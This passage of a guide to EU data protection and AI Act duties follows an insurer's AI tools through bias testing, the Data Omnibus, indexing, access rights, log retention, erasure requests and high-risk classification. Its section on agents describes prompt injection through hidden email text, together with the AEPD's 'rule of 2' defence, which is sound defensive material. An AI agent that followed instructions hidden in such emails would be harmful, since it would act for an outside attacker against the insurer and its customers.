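- (b) technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
- (c) only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, under strict controls and with a record of access;
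- (d) no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- (e) the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- (f) the company's records of processing explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Under condition (a), the insurer should first try an easier experiment that needs no data about real people. It can submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or place of birth and compare the scores. Tests for bias by sex or age do not need Article 4a, because sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, but they still need a legal basis under Article 6.

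Paired CVs can miss bias that works through schools, career gaps or postcodes, because made-up CVs may not reproduce these realistically. If the insurer has reason to suspect such bias, it can ask real applicants about their ethnic origin in a separate, voluntary form. It keeps the answers on its own system under an applicant number. The supplier processes the CVs as usual and returns the scores, which the insurer matches to the answers in-house. This respects condition (d) even though the tool runs on the supplier's servers. If the insurer finds a problem, it can give the supplier overall figures, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

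Numbers are likely to be the real obstacle. Suppose 500 people apply in a year, 50 of them from ethnic minorities, and the tool shortlists 90 of the other 450 (20%) but only 6 of the 50 (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which gives 8 percentage points plus or minus almost 10. Chance alone could explain the gap. It is difficult to call processing strictly necessary if it cannot answer the question, and condition (e) limits how long the insurer can keep answers in order to pool several years. A small employer may do better to ask the supplier for tests across many customers' applicants, each run under the same conditions by the company that holds the data.

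In Joint Opinion 1/2026 of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS accepted in principle a wider exception for bias testing. They wanted to keep the strict necessity test and limit the exception to cases where the harm from bias would be sufficiently serious. The legislators kept the test but met the second request only in part, since bias in a recruitment tool would fairly easily count as "likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights".

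Companies have grounds for the opposite complaint. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that developers and the people whose data they use share an interest in mitigating bias. If so, a rule that keeps the evidence from the supplier, who is usually the only party able to repair the model, protects applicants' privacy but somewhat reduces their chance of fair treatment. This objection is stronger for correcting bias than for detecting it, because the insurer can detect it alone.

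### The Data Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing several of these rules. Its Data Omnibus would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding it could identify the person. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would have gained an unconditional right to object. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would have covered sensitive data that a developer could not feasibly remove. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the changes and did not see them as a fundamental reversal of policy.

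The Council changed its mind about Article 88c, so spring summaries of its position are now wrong. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states opposed the clause outright. The compromise text of 21 May deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). It returned as Article 88bis in the position member states agreed on 21 October (document 14756/26).

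| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | No change to the GDPR | No change, but a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New Article 88c | Deleted | Back as Article 88bis |
| Sensitive data in AI development | New exception, Article 9(2)(k) | Exception not to cover data from prompts | Exception for incidental remnants only |

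*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the October text. Under that text, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI without asking for consent, but would still have to balance their interest against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. Developers could not deliberately collect sensitive data. If they found any in their training data, they would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

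Under Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but a processor would always remain subject to the GDPR. That matches the EDPB's reading of coded files held by a supplier. The Council would also require companies to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to result in a high risk, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

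Supporters value Article 88bis mainly for legal certainty. CERRE argues that doubts about the legal basis have held back European AI development, and that writing legitimate interest into the law would remove them. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Aura Salla, the centre-right MEP jointly responsible for the file, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

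Critics see the clause as a general permission. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and noyb argues that it would make AI processing automatically lawful. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), education unions object to the use of students' and teachers' data. Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had so far avoided rules for particular technologies.

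"Automatically lawful" goes too far if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen describes. But a clause that singles out AI could still influence how authorities and courts strike the balance, so noyb's concern is reasonable. The right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, which the Council refers to, normally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation, so it is weaker than the unconditional right that the Commission had proposed. Yet it now mostly applies to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, so extending it to every legal basis would add some protection. ZTFR's commentary *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that objecting achieves little once a model has learned from the data.

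noyb also says that Germany supported the Council's position. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany was not defending the GDPR, however. It had tried shortly before to exempt certain companies from the GDPR altogether, and it objected to the Council's text on other points, including weak protection for trade secrets.

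Article 88bis would change little for the insurer. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary from June on the Commission's version, notes that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI and must judge each case on its facts. Even with a legal basis for AI processing, fine-tuning on old emails might not be compatible with the reason customers wrote them. The exception for incidental remnants might not help either, because an insurer knows that its mailbox contains a lot of health data.

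The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Salla and the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, are working through more than 1,500 amendments, and Kaljurand has said she will accept no compromise on data protection. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

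## Access, retention and accuracy once the data are in use

Even with a legal basis for using a claim file, the insurer must still meet the duties in Article 5 of the GDPR, including minimisation (using only the data needed), accuracy, security and limited storage. An AI tool makes these duties harder to meet because it copies the file to several new places.

### One report's path through the drafting assistant

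The adjuster's report on the baker's kitchen fire is stored in a claims folder on a shared drive. Before anyone asks the assistant a question, its software splits the report into passages of a few hundred words, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the text and the numbers in an index.

The index holds a second copy of the report. If the insurer deletes the claim at the end of its retention period but leaves the passages in the index, it breaches the GDPR's limit on how long personal data may be kept. The index should therefore drop a passage as soon as its source file is deleted. An administrator can test this by deleting a dummy file and searching for it the next day.

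Indexing is also the best time to leave documents out. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, recommends cataloguing documents with labels such as source, age and quality. If the insurer also labels medical documents, it can keep the doctor's note about the son's asthma out of the index.

When the clerk asks for a letter, the software converts the request into numbers too and looks for the passages closest in meaning. Passages about another customer's kitchen fire will match closely, but the clerk does not need them. Filtering by claim number meets the duty of data minimisation here. If the adjuster has revised the estimate, both versions will match the request. A second filter should exclude superseded documents, because the GDPR's duty of accuracy covers outdated figures about a person.

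The software then combines the request, the passages and the earlier conversation into one prompt and sends it to the supplier. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security, which here means an encrypted connection, a business account and no web search. Clerks should open a new conversation for each claim, because otherwise the software resends the previous claimant's details with every request. The AEPD applies data minimisation to each operation separately. For example, checking the spelling of an email does not require the recipient's name, and sending it requires the name but no analysis of the text.

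The answer may contain mistakes, such as a neighbour's remark attributed to the baker. The assistant should show the passages it used, with links, so that the clerk can compare them with the draft. If an unchecked draft is saved in the claims folder, the software can index it, and the assistant may then repeat the mistake in later letters. Keeping drafts in a folder that the software does not index prevents this. The AEPD describes the same problem in systems that store their own output in long-term memory.

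The exchange can leave records in the clerk's chat history, the insurer's administration log and the supplier's log. Each needs its own deletion period.

### Files that staff should never have seen

AI office assistants usually search with the permissions of the person asking, so a clerk sees only what the clerk could already open. In most companies, employees can open far too much. People share folders with "everyone" to save time or send links that work for any employee, and a colleague who moves from personnel to claims may keep the old access rights.

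These errors did little harm while people had to know where to look. Now a clerk who asks the assistant how the department usually handles long absences may get a summary of a colleague's sick notes. The clerk did nothing wrong and may not realise that the file was off limits.

Overly broad access rights infringe the GDPR even without an AI assistant. Article 25 requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data are not accessible to an indefinite number of people. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital €400,000 partly because 985 accounts had a doctor's access rights, although the hospital had only 296 doctors. If an employee reads a colleague's sick notes through the assistant, that can also be a personal data breach, which the company must report to the authority within 72 hours unless a risk to the colleague is unlikely.

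The quickest remedy is to take the personnel, medical and legal folders out of the index before switching the assistant on. Staff can still open the files by hand, but this gives the insurer time to correct the access rights. The IT department can then list every folder and link that is open to the whole company or to large groups, starting with those that hold personal data. The head of the department that owns a folder should decide who needs it, because IT staff cannot know. Access should depend on a person's job, so that it ends when they change department.

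An administrator can check the result by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking the assistant about salaries, diagnoses and warning letters. The timing of permission checks also matters. If the software copies permissions into the index and rarely updates them, a person who has lost access to a file can still get its contents through the assistant. Checking permissions at each search avoids this. New links appear every week, so the insurer needs to repeat the review, perhaps every quarter.

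### Agents that act across several systems

An AI agent uses a language model to pursue a goal and can act on its own, for example by opening a database or sending a message. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant read incoming claims emails, look up the policy, enter the claim in the claims system and reply to the customer. The assistant would need access to the mailbox, the policy database and the claims system, a combination few employees have.

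The AEPD advises companies to apply the "need to know" principle to agents and to define, for each purpose, which services and data an agent may reach. Agents can often request less data for a given task, too. To check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could query the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, the claims agent can check in the policy database whether a policy was in force on the day of the fire without retrieving the customer's whole record.

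Agents often keep memory from one task to the next. The AEPD recommends separating it by purpose, case and user. Otherwise a login that an employee provided for one task could reappear in another, or details of one customer's claim could affect the reply to another customer.

The guide also warns of attacks by outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent processes, for example as white text on a white background in an email. The agent may follow them when it summarises the email, even if no employee has clicked on anything. The insurer would be an easy target because its claims mailbox accepts email from anyone.

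As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD adopts the "rule of 2". An agent may have any two of these properties, but not all three without human supervision:

- it processes input that the company does not control;
- it can reach sensitive information;
- it can act automatically, for example by sending messages or changing records.

The planned claims agent has all three. The insurer could have a clerk approve every reply and every change to the record, or it could let the agent send a fixed acknowledgement by itself but give it no access to customer files. The second option is safer, because a clerk who approves a hundred replies a day will soon stop reading them. Either way, the AEPD would require approval for sensitive steps, including irreversible ones such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task.

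The rule of 2 comes from cybersecurity, and the AEPD stresses that it is only a starting point. An agent can follow the rule and still breach the GDPR, for instance by using outdated information about a customer.

### How long to keep the logs

Logs show who used the assistant to look at a file, which can help the insurer uncover abuse and protect personal data. They can also harm the people in them, because they contain customers' details and a record of what each employee did all day. The AEPD warns that such records can turn into excessive surveillance of staff.

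The GDPR requires the insurer to decide how long it needs the data and to delete them after that, but it sets no fixed storage period. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For the uses in Annex III, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027.

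The two rules conflict less than they seem to. The six-month minimum applies only to high-risk systems, so the CV tool would have to comply, as would the life insurance tool if it is high-risk. The drafting assistant, the meeting transcriber and the chatbot have no minimum period, and the insurer cannot cite the AI Act to justify keeping their logs. For the CV tool, keeping the logs for six months is a legal obligation, which gives the insurer a legal basis under the GDPR. The minimum in Article 26(6) does not apply where EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law, but the GDPR's general principle of storage limitation is hardly specific enough to shorten the period.

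Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it does not require a copy of every prompt. The insurer could log the date, the applicant's number, the model version, the score and the reviewer, keep that record for six months or longer, and delete the full text of prompts much sooner. To investigate a suspicious score, it would still need to know what the model received. It can reconstruct most of that input if it keeps the instructions given to the model and the recruitment file, which already contains the CV.

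A similar division works when several tools use the same language model. The AEPD points out that the model's log then collects prompts from all of them and can hold a profile of a customer or employee that no single tool has. It suggests a "zero data retention" setting for the model, under which its log records only the source and type of each request. Each tool then keeps its own log, with its own deletion date. For the CV tool, the insurer must make sure this log still records the events the AI Act requires.

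Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, including insurers, keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. An insurer's compliance department may therefore decide on a retention period longer than six months.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

A lawsuit between other parties can also prevent a company's data from being deleted on schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to understand whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow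 the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the products affected by a court order to keep data that would otherwise be deleted.

| Affected | Spared |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise |
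| ChatGPT Team | ChatGPT Edu |
| API without a zero data retention agreement | API with zero data retention |

ChatGPT Team, which OpenAI has since renamed ChatGPT Business, was a paid product for businesses. The order did not affect OpenAI's promise not to train on these customers' data by default, but it required OpenAI to keep data they deleted. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

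The order put OpenAI in a difficult position with its European business customers. Article 28 of the GDPR does not let a processor set aside its customer's instructions because of a US court order. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed, but complied in the meantime.

The parties settled the matter by agreement in October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September. It had to keep data from before that date, except conversations from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. According to MLex, OpenAI also continued to preserve the output of certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

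Deletion resumed for European customers after about four months, under a deal they had no part in negotiating. Another court could issue a similar order against any American supplier. The insurer should insist on zero data retention for the life insurance tool, because its prompts consist almost entirely of health data. For the drafting assistant, a product that lets the administrator set the retention period may be enough. In ChatGPT Team, each user decided whether to keep a conversation, so the employer could not enforce a common retention period.

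### When a person asks for access, correction or erasure

Suppose the baker asks the insurer what data it holds about her. Under Articles 12 and 15 of the GDPR, she is entitled to a copy, normally free of charge and within one month. The insurer can extend the deadline by two months for complex requests. Besides the claim file, clerks' chats and saved drafts that mention her also contain her personal data. She can then ask for correction under Article 16 or erasure under Article 17.

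| Where the data are | Access | Correction | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and drafts | Search by name and claim number, and remove other people's data from the copy | Correct the saved text and inform anyone who received it | Delete the chats, even if the claim file has to stay |
| Index | The source documents normally cover it | Correct the source document, then update the index | Remove the source document or exclude it, then check the index |
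| Fine-tuned model | Supply the person's emails from the training data | Correct the training data and retrain; block false output until then | Retrain without the person's data; block output until then |

Searching is much easier if the insurer deletes chats regularly, because it has to supply only what exists when the request arrives. Once a request has arrived, it must not delete chats to avoid disclosing them. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a bank's access logs, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but normally not which employees had done so. The baker could probably ask when and why staff had searched her file through the assistant. Employees can make access requests too, and the AEPD notes that a duly justified request could cover the prompts they write.

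The insurer can refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend against legal claims, so it can keep the claim file until nobody can sue over the fire. It cannot use this reason to keep a clerk's chat containing the same details, because the claim file is enough for that purpose.

Suppliers cannot reliably delete one person's data from a fine-tuned model, so they may offer to filter its output instead. Filtering keeps the information out of the output but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is doubtful whether filtering counts as erasure if the model contains personal data.

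Retraining can be realistic for a small company. Training on the 10,000 job applications in the earlier example took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 23 hours to repeat this, and eight such chips would need about three hours. The insurer could collect erasure requests, remove those applicants from the training data and train a fresh copy of the original model every month. This works only if it has kept the original model and a training set in which it can find each person. A company that cannot retrain should not fine-tune on personal data.

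### False statements by chatbots

The right to correction assumes there is a record to correct. Fortune (2024) describes a complaint by noyb that tests whether a chatbot can comply with this right. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and Schrems confirmed that he was that person. When he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company replied that it could not. It also did not disclose which data had led to the false date or where they came from.

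noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) sets out the second complaint, which concerns a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and named his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

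According to noyb, OpenAI said in the first case that it could block data in response to certain prompts but could not correct the data. noyb objects that the false information stays in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it discloses. This objection is persuasive only if the model contains personal data. On the Hamburg authority's view it does not, and people could ask only for the false output to be stopped. noyb also argues that OpenAI's notice to users that ChatGPT can make mistakes cannot replace the duty of accuracy. That argument does not depend on whether the model contains personal data, because the output about Holmen was personal data either way, and a general warning did not make it more accurate.

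Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the first complaint alone, and by January 2025 the complaint was with the Irish Data Protection Commission. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending about 19 months after filing. The Holmen complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending after 20 months. ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer because it now searches the web when someone asks about a person.

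The insurer can correct errors more easily than OpenAI because its tools can answer from its own files, which it can correct. It should instruct the drafting assistant not to add facts about people from the model's general training, and have the chatbot say it does not know when the customer's file lacks the answer. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", in which a company runs a fixed set of questions with known answers and compares the results. For the life insurance tool, the insurer could use 50 invented medical files and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The test should reveal an error such as summarising "gave up smoking in 2009" as "smoker" before an applicant pays a higher premium because of it.

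### Proposed limits on access requests

People usually discover such errors by asking for their data, and the Data Omnibus could make that harder. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person exploits GDPR rights for purposes other than data protection. At present the purpose hardly matters. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their medical records even if they wanted it in order to sue the dentist.

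*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute of what the change would mean for workers. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec took four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim and asked how each would have gone under the proposed rules. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and explain certain automated systems.

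Under the proposal, the companies could have refused the requests on the grounds that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers would have had to make narrower requests, challenge the refusal or pay for legal help to get information that the companies already had. The researchers conclude that the burden would shift to workers, who often cannot prove unlawful monitoring without the employer's records.

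This is a legal thought experiment by researchers at a trade union institute, so it cannot show how many requests companies would refuse or how courts would read the new wording. Ponce Del Castillo also openly opposes the package, which *The Digital Omnibus* calls a deregulatory exercise that shifts costs onto workers. The central point is hard to dispute, however, because a dismissed employee nearly always has a purpose besides data protection. Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) makes a similar criticism and says the proposal copies industry lobbying demands almost word for word.

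In its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), BDA, the German employers' federation, asks for a clearly defined right of access and workable procedures, which it says would prevent abuse and still protect employees. Some requests are made mainly to put pressure on an employer in severance negotiations, and searching years of emails and chats is expensive.

The EDPB and the EDPS proposed a narrower solution in their joint opinion on the Data Omnibus. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, they welcome a clearer definition of abuse but would make it depend on abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. Under that test, the insurer could refuse someone who files requests only to cause trouble, but it would still have to answer a rejected applicant who wants to know how the CV tool scored her, even if she is considering a discrimination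 claim.

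## High-risk and banned uses of general tools

A rejected applicant who asks how a CV tool scored her is using a right under the GDPR. The AI Act may also protect her, depending on how it classifies the tool. The Act classifies AI by use rather than by technology, so even a drafting assistant can become high-risk when a recruiter uses it to score applicants.

A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, judged by the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published this draft only on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the final version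 should follow by the end of the year, though there was no sign of it in early December. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the national authorities that will enforce the rules are likely to start from them.

### The test in order

A company can classify an AI tool with four questions:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice? If so, nobody may use the system for it, whatever safeguards they add.
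2. Does Annex III list the use? If not, the system is not high-risk, unless it belongs to a regulated product such as a lift.
3. Does the system do only a minor task that Article 6(3) exempts?
4. Does the system profile people? If so, the exemption is not available.

An ordinary company is likely to be at risk of breaching only four of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. The first two cover AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The third covers social scoring, in which a person's social behaviour leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. An insurer that priced home policies by what customers post about their private lives would have to examine this ban closely. The fourth covers inferring emotions at work, and it is the easiest to breach by accident because ordinary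 call or meeting software can include this function.

Annex III is an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Four entries matter to the insurer: recognising emotions from biometric data (point 1(c)), recruitment and selection (4(a)), managing and monitoring workers (4(b)), and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (5(c)).

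A use can be on the high-risk list even if, as suppliers often stress, a person makes the final decision. The Commission gives this no weight because a human check does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so offering it cannot exempt a system from that status. The system does not have to determine the outcome either. In recruitment, it is enough that a score or shortlist appreciably influences the people who decide.

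Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates with examples from personnel work and public administration.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
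| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing the language of a manager's completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | An audit that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a case | Recommending how to decide the case |

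The Commission reads these conditions narrowly and assesses connected systems as a whole. A program that files CVs in a searchable database is exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption if it is part of a product that also ranks the applicants. The same applies to AI agents that work together on a listed use. Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), says the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

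A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do well in a job is. The audit of recruiters in the table does not qualify for this reason, although it would otherwise meet the condition on earlier decisions. The exemption is of little use for recruitment software, because it is hard to rank applicants without evaluating them.

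The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. A customer told that a product is exempt can look for the entry and ask to see the reasons. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Results for the five tools

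| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Not high-risk for letters and summaries | Annex III does not list claims correspondence |
| Meeting transcriber | Not high-risk for transcripts and action lists | It does not evaluate the participants |
| Website chatbot | Not high-risk, but subject to disclosure | It explains cover without assessing the customer |
| CV tool | High-risk | Point 4(a) lists the use, and ranking is profiling |
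| Life insurance summaries | Probably high-risk | The summary informs a decision on cover under point 5(c) |

The result for the drafting assistant applies only to the work the insurer bought it for. Point 5(c) of Annex III does not cover home insurance, and the Commission excludes claims handling even for health insurance. Annex III would therefore not apply if the insurer used the assistant to flag suspicious fire claims, although a wrong flag could seriously harm an honest claimant. Her protection would then come from the GDPR.

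A general assistant can become high-risk when the personnel department uses it. If a recruiter decides on the tasks and qualifications for a job and the assistant only writes the description, the Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task. If the assistant works out which qualifications the job needs, or compares applicants with them, the use is high-risk. Rating clerks on the assistant's usage statistics could also be high-risk, because point 4(b) of Annex III covers monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, even when their pay is unaffected.

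The same entry also limits how the transcriber can be used. Recording that a colleague has agreed to call a broker does not evaluate anyone, but the tool would fall under point 4(b) if it measured who talks most or who finishes their tasks late and sent the figures to the head of department. The Commission excludes software that supports workers without pressing them to produce more, provided that only the worker concerned sees the results. This exclusion covers a private reminder of a worker's own unfinished tasks.

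The chatbot is probably not high-risk if it only explains terms on the life insurance form. The Commission places this kind of help outside the high-risk category for credit applications, and there is no obvious reason to treat insurance forms differently. The chatbot would be high-risk if it collected health details and told customers whether the insurer would accept them or what they would pay.

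The CV tool is the clearest case because one of the Commission's examples is almost the same product. It compares CVs with a job description, produces scores and a "top 5", and lets recruiters override them. The Commission still treats it as high-risk because the scores are the main input to the decision.

Life insurance summaries are harder to classify. The Commission lists systems that review life insurance applications as high-risk, and describes them as usually combining data such as age, health and family history with mortality tables. The supplier could argue that its product contains no mortality tables and calculates no risk, but the Commission also considers it enough that a system's purpose is to provide information for a potential decision on cover, and the summaries are written only for that purpose.

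The supplier would therefore need the exemption for preparatory tasks. A tool that put the doctors' reports in date order and linked each questionnaire answer to the page that supports it would probably qualify. A tool that writes a one-page summary does more than this because it selects which findings the underwriter sees, which is close to labelling documents as useful or less useful. If the summary calls the applicant an "elevated cardiac risk", the tool is evaluating her health, which is profiling.

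The insurer should plan for high-risk status unless the supplier can show a documented assessment that addresses these points. It could also ask for a version that only sorts and links. Some of its life policies may fall outside point 5(c), since the Commission excludes insurance-based investment products. Point 5(c) does cover policies that pay off a loan when the borrower dies.

### Software that scores tone

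Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Some call and meeting software scores people on friendliness, calm or engagement. Whether such a score is lawful depends mainly on what the software analyses and whose emotions it infers.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data includes voice, facial expressions and typing rhythm, but not the content of what someone types. The Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering only these systems, so judging mood purely from words falls outside it.

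| What the software scores | Result |
|---|---|
| The clerk's voice, for friendliness or irritation | Banned |
| The customer's voice, for anger | High-risk under point 1(c) |
| The clerk's words in a transcript, for politeness | Not emotion recognition, but high-risk under point 4(b) |
| The loudness of the clerk's voice, with no conclusion about mood | Not emotion recognition, but high-risk if the insurer uses it to evaluate the clerk |

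The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include call-centre software that measures customers' satisfaction or anger from their voices. Article 50(3) would also require an insurer using such software to tell customers that it is operating, as the law firm Covington notes. The software must separate the two voices, because a score for the whole call would also reflect the clerk's mood. If managers rated clerks by how angry their customers sounded, the insurer would be evaluating its staff, which point 4(b) also covers.

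Renaming the score "engagement" or "positive energy" does not help, because either one, measured from someone's voice, would be hard to distinguish from an emotion. The Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion. Tiredness and pain are physical states, so a system that only detects them is not recognising emotions.

Some suppliers might offer tone scores as coaching that only the clerk can see. That would help under point 4(b), but probably not under the ban in Article 5(1)(f), which has no exception for private feedback. The Commission's example of a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood counts as emotion recognition even if nobody else sees the results.

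This reading is weakest for transcripts. Article 5(1)(f) itself does not mention biometric data, so a court could apply the ban to mood scores based on words alone. A transcript that records sighs, pauses and raised voices also contains information about the speaker's voice. To check whether letters and calls are polite, the insurer can have a supervisor read a sample, which avoids the question of whether the ban applies.

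For the meeting transcriber, the simplest rule is to switch emotion recognition off everywhere. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include virtual spaces where people work, so a video meeting counts, and guests from other firms are at work too. The Commission also notes that such systems have limited reliability, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so inconsistently.

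### When a company becomes the provider

A company that buys a high-risk system is normally its deployer. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act it takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service, for instance by presenting the CV tool to applicants as its own product. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
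- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, for instance by fine-tuning the CV tool in a way that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company with a general drafting assistant is most likely to become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the assistant's purpose. Suppose the personnel department saves a prompt that tells the assistant to score every CV from one to ten, and uses it for each vacancy. The company has then turned a writing aid into a recruitment system. It would need to manage risks throughout the system's life, test and document it, design the human oversight, ensure accuracy and security, and complete a conformity assessment, which is the formal check that the system meets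 the legal requirements.

It is less clear what happens if one recruiter pastes in a few CVs. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. This suggests that an isolated prompt against company rules is misuse, while a template that a whole department relies on is a new purpose. The Act does not say when misuse becomes a new purpose. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidance on Article 25 and on substantial modification among the Commission's plans. Even a single prompt containing a CV already has to comply with the GDPR.

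When a company becomes the provider in one of these ways, Article 25(2) obliges the original supplier to help it. Under the text marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. If the supplier clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, the 2026 wording expressly releases it from both cooperating and handing over documents.

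This gives suppliers a reason to exclude high-risk uses. If a supplier presents its tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out those uses, the European Commission treats them as part of the intended purpose, and the tool itself counts as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or sales pages promote such uses.

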